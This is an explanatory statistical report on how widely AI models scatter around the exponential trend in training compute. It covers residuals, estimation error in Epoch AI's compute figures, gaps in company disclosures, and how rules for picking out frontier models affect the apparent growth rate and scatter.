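# How far AI models deviate from the exponential trend in training compute

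## What does it mean for an AI model to lie above or below the compute trend?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Among leading models, it has grown roughly exponentially since about 2010. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, so researchers and governments use it to gauge the size of an AI project. They usually summarize its growth as a single rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, gives about 5x per year for the most compute-intensive models, which would mean roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the growth continued.

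A growth rate describes a line through many models. Individual models fall above and below that line, some very far from it, and the growth rate alone does not show how far. Measuring the distance requires a unit, a line and a rule for deciding which models to include.

### Counting operations

During training, a program feeds examples to a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation, so training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. Because the totals are so large, analysts write them in shorthand, with 1e21 for a 1 followed by 21 zeros.

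Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains the main public database of AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took 8.1e21 FLOP. OpenAI reported that the work, which was spread over many chips, was equivalent to running a single V100 chip for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips averaged 30% of that speed. Such assumptions add errors to the data. The estimate also leaves out the trial runs that developers use to choose a model's settings, since papers seldom report them.

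These totals would be unreadable on a chart with an ordinary linear scale. In Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010, the first entry is a small vision network from the University of Montreal, at 3.5e14 FLOP. The largest is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, more than a trillion times as much. On a linear chart one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, the 2020 language model GPT-3 would be 0.6 millimetres above the bottom. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that many people regard as the start of the deep learning boom, would be a millionth of a millimetre above it.

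A logarithmic scale solves this by giving every factor of ten the same height. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM, so about 12 OOM separate the Montreal network from Grok 4. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, because multiplying by the same factor every year adds the same height every year.

### The line and its slope

The standard description of the trend is a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithm of compute:

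log10 C = a + b t + e

Here C is a model's training compute in FLOP, and t is its publication date in years since a starting point such as January 2010. The intercept a is the height of the line at that starting point, and the slope b is the growth rate in OOM per year. The last term, e, is how far the model lies above or below the line at its date. The usual fitting method, least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared e's. A model 2 OOM from the line therefore adds four times as much to the sum as a model 1 OOM away, so a few extreme models can tilt the line.

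Analysts state the slope as a yearly multiple, a doubling time, or the time a tenfold increase takes, and each converts into the others. With a slope of b = 0.63 OOM per year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.63, or about 4.3x, each year. A doubling is log10(2) = 0.301 OOM, so it takes 0.301 / 0.63 = 0.48 years, or about 5.7 months. A tenfold increase is 1 OOM, so it takes 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6 years.

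Rounding distorts growth rates more in OOM than in the other two units. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives slopes of 0.7 OOM per year for 2010 to 2022 and 0.6 for 2012 to 2022. These convert to 5x and 4x per year, but almost all of that gap comes from rounding. The doubling times in the same table, 5.6 and 5.7 months, correspond to growth of 4.4x and 4.3x per year.

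### The residual

A single model's residual, e, is the logarithm of its compute minus the value of the line at its date. Suppose a model used 1e22 FLOP and the line is at 1e21 on its publication date. The residual is 22 − 21 = +1 OOM, so the model used ten times the compute that the trend implies. A model with 1e20 FLOP on the same day has a residual of −1 OOM.

The distance from the trend can also be expressed as time. The trend rises 0.63 OOM a year, so it takes about 1.6 years to rise 1 OOM. The first model is therefore about 1.6 years ahead of trend, and the second is about 1.6 years behind. A model with twice the expected compute is less than six months ahead, while one with a thousand times the expected compute is nearly five years ahead.

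A model's residual depends on which models the trend line was fitted to, so a claim that a model is "above trend" is incomplete unless it names them. AlphaCode, a program-writing model that DeepMind published in February 2022, used about 2.4e23 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all their systems since 2010 reaches about 6e22 FLOP at the start of 2022, which puts AlphaCode 0.6 OOM above trend. They also fitted a separate line to only the largest systems, which reaches about 8e23 FLOP and puts AlphaCode 0.5 OOM below trend.

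### Which models define the trend

Most published fits draw on one collection, which began with the 123 "milestone" systems that Sevilla and colleagues assembled for their 2022 paper. The systems go back to the 1950s, but 98 of them are from 2010 or later. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Citations take years to accumulate, so the selection of systems from 2020 onward relied partly on judgement.

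Epoch AI has expanded the collection ever since. For its 2024 update, it had 333 compute estimates for notable models published between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as in 2022. The full database now holds over 3,700 models, but many fail the notability tests or lack a compute estimate. The latest fit to notable models since 2010 uses 428 of them.

Epoch AI's criteria for notable models have changed over time. Under the current documentation, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or comparable historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can admit other models at their discretion. An expensive model can therefore enter on cost alone, while a cheap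 one has to qualify another way. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI favours the version that used the most compute. Both rules tilt the sample towards high-compute models, which affects the residuals.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models, a narrower group than notable models, as those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Because they are selected by compute, they lie near the top of the notable models' compute range. The choice of ten has little effect on the slope. Epoch AI found growth of between 5.15x and 5.44x per year with any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20.

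Epoch AI's main published rates are these, with the conversions worked out as above:

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% confidence interval) | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 0.61 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
| Notable, latest fit | since 2010 | 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x) | 0.67 | 5.4 months |
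| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x (4x to 6x) | 0.70 | 5.2 months |

The last row is the most current. It comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, except for the interval, which comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Epoch AI still uses 4.4x per year as a headline figure for notable models, although its latest fit gives 4.7x. Small differences in the rate compound, so over ten years, growth of 5.3x a year leads to 13 times as much compute as growth of 4.1x. A single rate for the whole period also assumes that the slope never changed, which is doubtful for the frontier.

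### A precise rate and scattered models

Models do not keep close to the trend line, even though the confidence intervals in the table are narrow. For the latest fit, the ends of the interval lie within about 10% of the central estimate of 4.7x.

GPT-4 came out on March 15, 2023, with an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP of training compute. Twelve days later, Google DeepMind published SigLIP 400M, a vision model trained with 4.9e21 FLOP. Both are in the data behind the 4.7x figure, and their compute differs by a factor of more than 4,000. Two models published nine days apart that summer differ by almost 8 OOM. PeptideBERT, a biology model from Carnegie Mellon University, used 4.9e16 FLOP, and Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, used 3.8e24. The trend line rises by about 4% in nine days.

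Both facts can hold because they concern different quantities. The confidence interval describes how well the data pin down the slope. Its width depends on the standard error of b, which in the textbook case is

standard error of b = s / (s_t × √n)

where s is the residual standard deviation (the typical size of a residual, in OOM), s_t is the standard deviation of the publication dates and n is the number of models. With four times as many models over the same period, the standard error halves. The scatter s stays where it was, since adding models to a database does nothing to bring the existing ones closer together.

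A prediction interval answers the other question, namely where a single new model is likely to fall. Its width is proportional to

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / (n × s_t²))

where t is the new model's date and t̄ is the average date in the data. The second and third terms reflect uncertainty about the line, and they shrink as n grows. The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter and never shrinks. With 428 models, and a date two standard deviations from the average, the second and third terms together come to about 0.012. The interval is then less than 1% wider than it would be if the true line were known perfectly. Almost all the uncertainty about a single notable model is scatter, and a better estimate of the growth rate would barely reduce it. (Both formulas assume that the true trend is straight, and that the residuals are independent of each other and equally spread at every date.)

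People often confuse these two kinds of uncertainty. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomized experiments on how readers interpret scientific findings. They found that emphasizing the precision of an estimate over the variability of individual outcomes can lead to sizable misperceptions, even among experts. Reports on AI compute invite the same mistake when they give a growth rate and its confidence interval but not the spread of individual models around the trend.

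### Why R-squared does not measure the scatter

Many fits come with one more statistic, R-squared, and it is tempting to read it as a measure of how tightly the models hug the line. It is the variance of the fitted values divided by the variance of the data, and it runs from 0, when the fitted line is flat, to 1, when every point lies on the line. For a log-linear trend it works out as

R² = b² × Var(t) / (b² × Var(t) + s²)

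Var(t) is the variance of the publication dates, and it grows with the length of the period. Suppose growth is 0.63 OOM per year, publication dates are spread evenly and the residual standard deviation is 1.5 OOM throughout. R-squared is then 0.35 over six years and 0.68 over twelve, because the same scatter is smaller relative to the total growth over the longer period.

Sevilla and colleagues obtained an R-squared of 0.70 for all their models from 2010 to 2022, but only 0.33 for those from 2016 to 2022. Slower growth explains part of the drop, since compute doubled every 6.7 months in the later period, compared with every 5.6 months over the full period. The later period is also half as long, which can explain the rest of the drop without any increase in scatter around the trend.

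A straight line can also have a high R-squared when the true trend is curved. Lecture notes on regression from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) include a simulation in which the true relationship is a curve that first falls and then rises. A straight line fitted to the simulated points still has an R-squared of 0.745. The notes also warn against comparing R-squared between data sets and against using it to judge the size of prediction errors.

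The residual standard deviation is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), so it means the same thing in a six-year fit as in a fifteen-year one, and it converts directly into a range for individual models. If the residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, about two-thirds of models lie between one-tenth and ten times the trend value.

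## How accurately is each model's training compute known?

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so most residuals are calculated from outsiders' estimates. A model can appear to have used ten times the compute the trend predicts either because it did or because an analyst overestimated its compute. The scatter around the trend therefore reflects both real differences between models and errors in the data.

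Analysts use two main methods to estimate a model's training compute. They either count the operations that the model's design requires or calculate from the hardware and the training time. Sevilla and colleagues trace both methods to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI.

### Counting from the design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, with one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

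training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The larger version of the model had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 2.13e8 × 7.5e9 = 9.6e18 FLOP.

Adding up the operations layer by layer should be more exact. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI's description of its methods, this approach gives 7.0e18 FLOP for the same model, 0.14 OOM lower than the simple rule. Most of the gap comes from the attention layers, where the calculation uses 64 numbers per token as input, although the model represents each token with 1,024. Using 1,024 raises the total to 9.3e18 FLOP, within 3% of the simple rule. An error of 0.14 OOM is small compared with the distances between models, but few models are as well documented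 as this one.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The rule should count only these active parameters, so an analyst who knows just the total will overestimate training compute. Published figures also may not be directly comparable, because some papers count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two.

### Estimating from the hardware

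The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For ImageGPT, the calculation is 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP.

The assumed utilisation of 30% is at the low end of Epoch AI's typical range for large training runs. At the high end, 50%, the estimate would be 0.22 OOM higher. The number format can matter more, because many chips calculate much faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model on one V100 for a week but did not report the number format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty (0.6 OOM). Because of such gaps, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough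 information.

Some errors affect many models at once and can tilt the trend line without adding scatter. Utilisation is one possible source. Among the 22 frontier models since 2018 for which Epoch AI had figures, it grew about 1.1x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. An analyst who assumed constant utilisation would understate compute growth by that factor, estimating 4.2x per year if the true rate were 4.6x.

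When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undocumented model's score. This works only if the undocumented model turns compute into performance as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve, and recent models often don't. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures released by Anthropic, describes three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Their scores on a combined capability index still rose from 130 to 140.5. An analyst working from scores alone could mistake better training methods for more compute.

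### What counts as one training run

Training compute excludes failed and trial runs, so it understates a project's total compute. The boundaries of the final run are also unclear, because developers now train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In later stages, it may learn from chosen examples (fine-tuning) or practise tasks and receive rewards for success (reinforcement learning).

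Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's total, along with the compute of any existing model the developer built on, and records fine-tuning separately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as all the operations used in training, but recommends measuring only the large pretraining run, to avoid measuring again after each round of fine-tuning. Whether to count the later stages matters little when they use little compute. But if a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, two correct estimates can differ by a factor of 2, or 0.3 OOM, because only one includes the reinforcement learning.

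Data generation raises a similar problem. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero learned from simulated games, and playing those games took most of their training compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes both as outliers. Language model developers now generate training data too. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan named synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning as large uses of the company's compute.

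A developer can also resume training an existing model and release several versions along the way. Each version may appear as a separate point on the chart, although the versions share most of their training compute. A wrong assumption about the original run would shift all of these points in the same direction, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

### How large the errors are

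Sevilla and colleagues assumed fairly small errors. They multiplied each estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of this error is 0.602 / √12, or about 0.17 OOM.

Epoch AI now gives each training compute estimate its own confidence grade. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges have been defined as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. About one estimate in ten should therefore fall outside its range, and errors can exceed a factor of 31.

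Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, since it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The central estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP, with a range of 6.8e23 to 6.5e26. The low end is roughly twice the compute of GPT-3, and the high end exceeds the estimate for Grok 4, the largest in the database.

The grades may overstate the error in compute. Each entry has a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, and the grade reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A model with well-documented compute but an unknown dataset size can still count as speculative.

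Comparing the bands with the scatter requires converting the bands to standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. A factor of 10 is 1 OOM, so the middle grade has a standard deviation of 1 / 1.645, or 0.61 OOM. The shape of the distribution matters little here, because the same band would give 0.64 OOM if all errors within a fixed range were equally likely.

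### Separating error from real spread

If the errors are unrelated to the models' true distances from the trend, the variances add:

observed variance = real variance + error variance

The residuals for frontier models have an observed standard deviation of about 0.73 OOM (derived below), so their variance is about 0.53. Subtracting the error variance and taking the square root gives the real spread. The table does this for each band, treating every model as if it fell in that band.

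| Assumed error | Standard deviation of error (OOM) | Share of observed variance | Real spread (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2, as assumed in 2022 | 0.17 | 6% | 0.71 |
| Confident, factor of 3 | 0.29 | 16% | 0.67 |
| Likely, factor of 10 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.40 |
| Speculative, factor of 31 | 0.91 | 154% | impossible |

With the narrow error band, almost all the scatter reflects real differences in training compute, but with the middle band, most of it is estimation error, and the true differences between frontier models are only slightly more than half as large as they appear.

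The widest error band cannot apply to all the models, because it would produce more scatter than the data contain. A minority of the estimates could still be speculative. If the rest were all Confident, speculative ones could make up as much as 60% of the sample, but only if every model's true compute lay exactly on the trend line. If the true values had a spread of 0.4 OOM, the limit would be 39%. The typical estimate behind the older part of the trend must therefore be much more accurate than the one for GPT-4.

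The same calculation shows how far to trust a single outlier. Suppose a model appears to be 1 OOM above the trend. If errors and true distances are both normally distributed, the model's expected true distance is 1 OOM multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from true distances. That is 0.84 OOM for a Confident estimate, but only 0.31 OOM if every estimate is Likely.

The assumption that errors are unrelated to models' real distances from the trend is doubtful for two reasons. First, when information is missing, Epoch AI may estimate compute by comparison with typical training runs. This pulls unusual models towards the trend and hides some of the real spread, so the subtraction can remove too much. Second, models are placed in the frontier group based on their estimated compute. An overestimate makes a model more likely to enter the top ten and an underestimate makes it less likely,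 so the group will tend to contain too many overestimates and its trend line will tend to be too high.

### What companies disclosed by late 2026

All of this concerns only models that have an estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that no company had directly reported the training compute of any model on a timeline of leading models. Almost none of the models from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. The accompanying chart of notable models omitted half of them, mostly frontier models. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that the companies already have the numbers and could publish them at any time.

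Anthropic has published measurements of how it divides its compute between activities, but nobody can convert these shares into the FLOP of a training run. The measurements appeared in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives two of the results, for the week of July 13 to 20. Safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%.

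In December, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's pretraining losses, which measure the result of pretraining rather than the number of operations. On the same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report. McCandlish later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

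This ceiling is the closest thing to a company figure for a recent leading model, but it is too loose to calculate a residual. A model below 1e26 FLOP could have used 9e25 or 1e25, which are almost 1 OOM apart. It is also unclear which models "most" includes. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement.

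Nesov's estimates show how uncertain outside guesses have become. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, based partly on what the company charges for using them. After the disclosure, Nesov assumed half as many chips and a number format that runs at half the speed, which together cut the estimate to about a quarter. The new figure is still a guess, and the revision of 0.6 orders of magnitude is well within the band for a Likely estimate.

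### How missing models bias the trend

The models missing from the fit are disproportionately recent frontier models, which can distort both the slope and the scatter. If models were missing at random, the fit would be less precise but still right on average.

Suppose that models' training compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM around the trend, but that no estimates exist for the half of models from the last two years that lie above it. The remaining recent models would lie 0.8 OOM below the true trend on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 OOM. Recent models would therefore appear to have less training compute, and to vary less, than they actually do.

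The gap would lower the slope more in a shorter series. In a 16-year series with models spread evenly over time, it would reduce a true growth rate of 4.7x per year to about 4.5x. In a seven-year series, it would reduce 5x to 3.9x. The gap could therefore distort fits to recent language models much more than fits that go back to 2010, and it could distort extrapolations from the recent fits even more.

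Real data show the same sensitivity. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of training for 63 frontier models since 2018. The product of the three growth rates is about 3.6x per year, while the direct fit to training compute gives 4.2x. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing values, because each trend was fitted to a different subset of the models. For the models where all three quantities are known, the product grows by 4.3x per year.

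The direction of the bias in 2026 is harder to judge than the example suggests, because the example assumes that the missing models used more compute than the documented ones. That was the natural guess for leading models until December, but any Claude model below 1e26 FLOP used at least 0.7 OOM less compute than the estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025. If many of the missing models also used less compute, a frontier trend fitted to the documented ones could be too steep.

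## How widely do models scatter around the trend?

The training compute of a typical notable model is a factor of about 64 above or below the trend, which is nearly three years of growth. For frontier models, the typical distance is a factor of five to seven, or about one year of growth. Both figures follow from an appendix to Epoch AI's 2024 update, which compares several kinds of fit by their errors.

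### The published errors

The appendix estimates error by cross-validation. This method splits the models into ten groups, fits a line to nine of the groups and measures how far the models in the tenth lie from it. It repeats this for each group in turn and averages the squared distances. The square root of that average is the residual standard deviation for models not used to fit the line. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so with this many models the result barely differs from the ordinary residual standard deviation.

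The table uses the errors for the simple log-linear fit. Epoch AI published only the mean squared errors and growth rates, and the other columns are calculated from those.

| Models | Mean squared error | Residual standard deviation (OOM) | As a factor | In years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 3.27 | 1.81 | 64 | 2.9 |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 2.96 | 1.72 | 53 | 1.8 |
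| Google DeepMind's largest models | 1.37 | 1.17 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Frontier models (top ten) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 0.53 | 0.73 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Top ten language models | 0.51 | 0.71 | 5 | 0.7 |

The last column divides each group's standard deviation by its growth rate to express the scatter in years. Language models scatter almost as widely as notable models overall, but their trend rose faster, by 9.5x per year, so the same deviation from the trend equals fewer years of growth.

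If the residuals follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of notable models lie between 1/64 and 64 times the trend value. The top of that range is about 4,100 times the bottom. The gap between GPT-4 and SigLIP 400M is only slightly wider, so it is unremarkable among notable models.

Estimation error explains little of the scatter in the broad group. Even if every estimate were accurate only to within a factor of 10 (the "Likely" grade), errors would account for 11% of the variance, and the real spread would still be 1.7 orders of magnitude. At the frontier, the same errors could account for most of the variance.

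Estimates of the scatter are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the mean squared error ranged from 2.85 to 3.66 for notable models (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 1.9 orders of magnitude, or OOM) and from 0.47 to 0.97 for frontier models (0.7 to 1.0 OOM). Letting the trend line's slope change once lowers the scatter of frontier models from 0.86 to 0.79 OOM, or from 0.73 to 0.71 OOM without the two AlphaGo programs.

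### Checking the units

The appendix does not say which logarithm the errors use. In base-10 logarithms, an error of 1.81 means a factor of 64, but in natural logarithms it means a factor of only 6. The confidence interval of the growth rate can settle the question, because the formula for the standard error of the slope also gives the spread of the publication dates:

s_t = s / (standard error of b × √n)

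The errors for notable models must be in base-10 logarithms, because natural logarithms would imply too narrow a spread of publication dates. The 90% interval for growth in training compute runs from 3.67x to 4.62x per year, or 0.565 to 0.665 OOM, so the standard error is 0.100 / (2 × 1.645), or about 0.030 OOM per year. With n = 333 and s = 1.81 OOM, this implies that the publication dates have a standard deviation of 3.3 years. If the errors were in natural logarithms, s would be 0.79 OOM and the implied standard deviation would be only 1.4 years. In Epoch AI's later list of notable models, the dates up to May 2024 have a standard deviation of about 3.4 years.

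The individual models in that list lead to the same conclusion. The standard deviation of log compute is 1.93 OOM for the 64 models from 2023 and 1.91 OOM for the 20 models from 2017. The trend rises by less than 0.7 OOM within a year, which adds very little to these figures.

The latest fit also shows roughly the same scatter, although it covers 428 models, almost a hundred more than before. It has an R-squared of 0.60 and a slope of 0.67 OOM per year, and the models' dates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. Solving the R-squared formula for s gives 0.67 × 3.5 × √(0.40 / 0.60), or about 1.9 OOM.

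### Why the frontier looks tidier

Frontier models lie closer to their trend line largely because of how they are selected. A model counts as frontier only if it is among the ten largest to date, which removes models from the lower part of the distribution but not the upper part.

The top-ten rule is strict. Just before GPT-4's release, the largest model in Epoch AI's list was Google's Minerva, at 2.7e24 FLOP, and the tenth largest was DeepMind's Chinchilla, at 5.8e23. A new model could be at most 0.7 OOM below the record and still qualify. Falcon-40B, released the same day as GPT-4, was trained with 2.4e23 FLOP, which was about eight times the geometric mean for notable models in 2023 but too little for the top ten.

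How much scatter should such a rule leave? The answer depends on the share of models that pass it. Epoch AI does not give the number of frontier models, but it can be worked out from another figure in the appendix, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). This is a score for comparing fits, and for a straight line with normally distributed errors it is

BIC = n × (ln(2πs²) + 1) + 2 ln n

For all notable models, n = 333 and s² = 3.27 give a score of 1,351, almost exactly the published 1,352. For frontier models, the published score of 239 and s² = 0.74 imply that n is about 90, so the frontier group is about 27% of the notable models.

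Suppose that the residuals of all notable models follow a bell curve and that the rule keeps the top 27%. The standard deviation of the remaining models, as a fraction of the original, is

√(1 + zλ − λ²)

Here z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.61 for the top 27%. λ is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the share kept, or 0.331 / 0.27 = 1.22. The fraction is 0.50, so a scatter of 1.81 OOM shrinks to about 0.9 OOM.

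The published figure for scatter around the trend is 0.86 orders of magnitude (OOM). Selecting only the largest models would by itself make the scatter about as narrow as it is at the frontier, even if their developers followed the trend no more closely than anyone else. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the cut-off stays a constant distance above the trend, which it does not.

Results from 2022 show the same effect. Sevilla and colleagues tried three thresholds for selecting the largest models of 2016 to 2022. If the publication dates were evenly spread, their regressions imply a scatter of 0.47 OOM for the strictest threshold, which kept 20 models, and 0.55 OOM for the loosest, which kept 32. For all models in the same period, the scatter is 1.3 OOM.

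Related models make the frontier look even less scattered. Four of the ten largest models before GPT-4 were Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM and three models built from it, Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM. All four have training compute estimates between 2.5e24 and 2.7e24 FLOP.

Record-setting models follow their trend most closely. Ten models in the list set a record between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025. A line fitted to these ten has a slope of 0.68 OOM per year and a residual standard deviation of 0.25 OOM, a factor of 1.8. A rising line fits this series easily because each record must exceed the last, and a model that falls just short of the record is left out instead of adding a low point.

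### Two AlphaGo programs

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, only two of about 90 models, lowers the mean squared error around the frontier trend by 28%, from 0.74 to 0.53.

The estimates for both programs have since fallen. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's later list puts it at 6.5e20 FLOP, roughly 300 times lower. The later estimate could be lower because it leaves out the simulated games that the program learned from.

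At 6.5e20 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero would rank fifth among the models released by October 2017, well behind Google's translation system GNMT at 6.6e21. It would still be a frontier model, but not an extreme one, so 0.73 OOM is the better figure for the frontier's scatter, whichever way one counts simulated games. The revision of 2.5 OOM is more than three times the frontier's residual standard deviation, which shows how much an outlier can depend on how its compute is counted.

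### Competing definitions of the frontier

Analysts have used at least five rules to pick out the largest models, and some rules are much more sensitive than others to a single extreme model. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, kept models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, which allows models up to 1 OOM below the record and any amount above it. Epoch AI later described the rule as keeping models "within 10%" of the record, which would be far stricter.

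Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses nearly the same rule as Lohn to define models "near the frontier". A median of three notable models a year have met it. About six models a year met the top-ten rule between 2010 and May 2024.

The 2022 paper called a model "large-scale" if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from around the same time. It also examined record-setting models in an appendix. For language models, Epoch AI's current dashboard uses the five largest.

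The table uses Epoch AI's later list to show how much compute a new model needed under each rule just before and after GPT-4 came out. For the third rule, the contemporaries are the notable models of 2023, first without GPT-4 and then with it.

| Rule | Used by | Before GPT-4 (FLOP) | After GPT-4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the ten largest to date | Epoch AI, 2024 | 5.8e23 | 6.3e23 |
| Among the five largest to date | Epoch AI, 2026 | 2.5e24 | 2.5e24 |
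| 0.76 standard deviations above contemporaries | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | about 8e23 | about 9e23 |
| At least 10% of the record | Lohn, 2023 | 2.7e23 | 2.1e24 |
| Above the record | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 appendix | 2.7e24 | 2.1e25 |

GPT-4 used almost eight times as much compute as any earlier model. This raised the requirement for every later model by the same factor under the two rules based on the record, but by only 9% under the top-ten rule, where GPT-4 took one of the ten places.

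An outlier can even leave a period with no qualifying models. AlphaGo Zero used 2e23 FLOP, so under the 10% rule, the models that follow need at least 2e22 FLOP to qualify. No model from 2018 in Epoch AI's list used that much.

Trends fitted only to record-setting models are the most fragile. Sevilla and colleagues warn against them because outliers are likely to dominate the result. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raised the number of records between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, because smaller models could then set records, and raised R-squared from 0.66 to 0.93. If the records were evenly spread in time, the scatter around the trend fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 OOM.

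The choice of rule also affects the estimated growth rate. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x per year for the top ten models but 3.7x for models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of their contemporaries. Over 14 years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 100. Adding small models to the database changes the average used in the second rule, which Epoch AI gave as one reason for replacing that rule.

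The number of places in the top group matters far less. These are some of Epoch AI's growth rates for cut-offs from 5 to 20, including the lowest and the highest:

| Group | Growth per year (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5.32x (4.85x to 5.76x) |
| Top 10 | 5.27x (4.83x to 5.67x) |
| Top 11 (lowest) | 5.15x (4.75x to 5.59x) |
| Top 15 | 5.32x (4.86x to 5.79x) |
| Top 17 (highest) | 5.44x (4.95x to 5.95x) |
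| Top 20 | 5.43x (5.00x to 5.89x) |

The differences are well within the confidence intervals. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI also found no statistically significant differences between the top 5, top 10 and top 15.

The scatter could vary with group size even if the slope does not, and Epoch AI did not report the scatter for each size. The bell-curve calculation suggests that it would change slowly, from a standard deviation of about 0.8 OOM for the top 15% of notable models to about 1.0 OOM for the top 40%.

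### The long lower tail

Epoch AI describes the distribution of training compute as heavy-tailed, with a few models at the frontier and many that use far less. Among the 64 models from 2023, for example, Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounts for more than a third of the total compute, while the smaller half of the models together account for less than 0.5%.

We can infer little about the shape of the residuals from a heavy upper tail in FLOP, because the residuals are logarithms. Even if they were exactly normally distributed, the same data in FLOP would have a very heavy upper tail.

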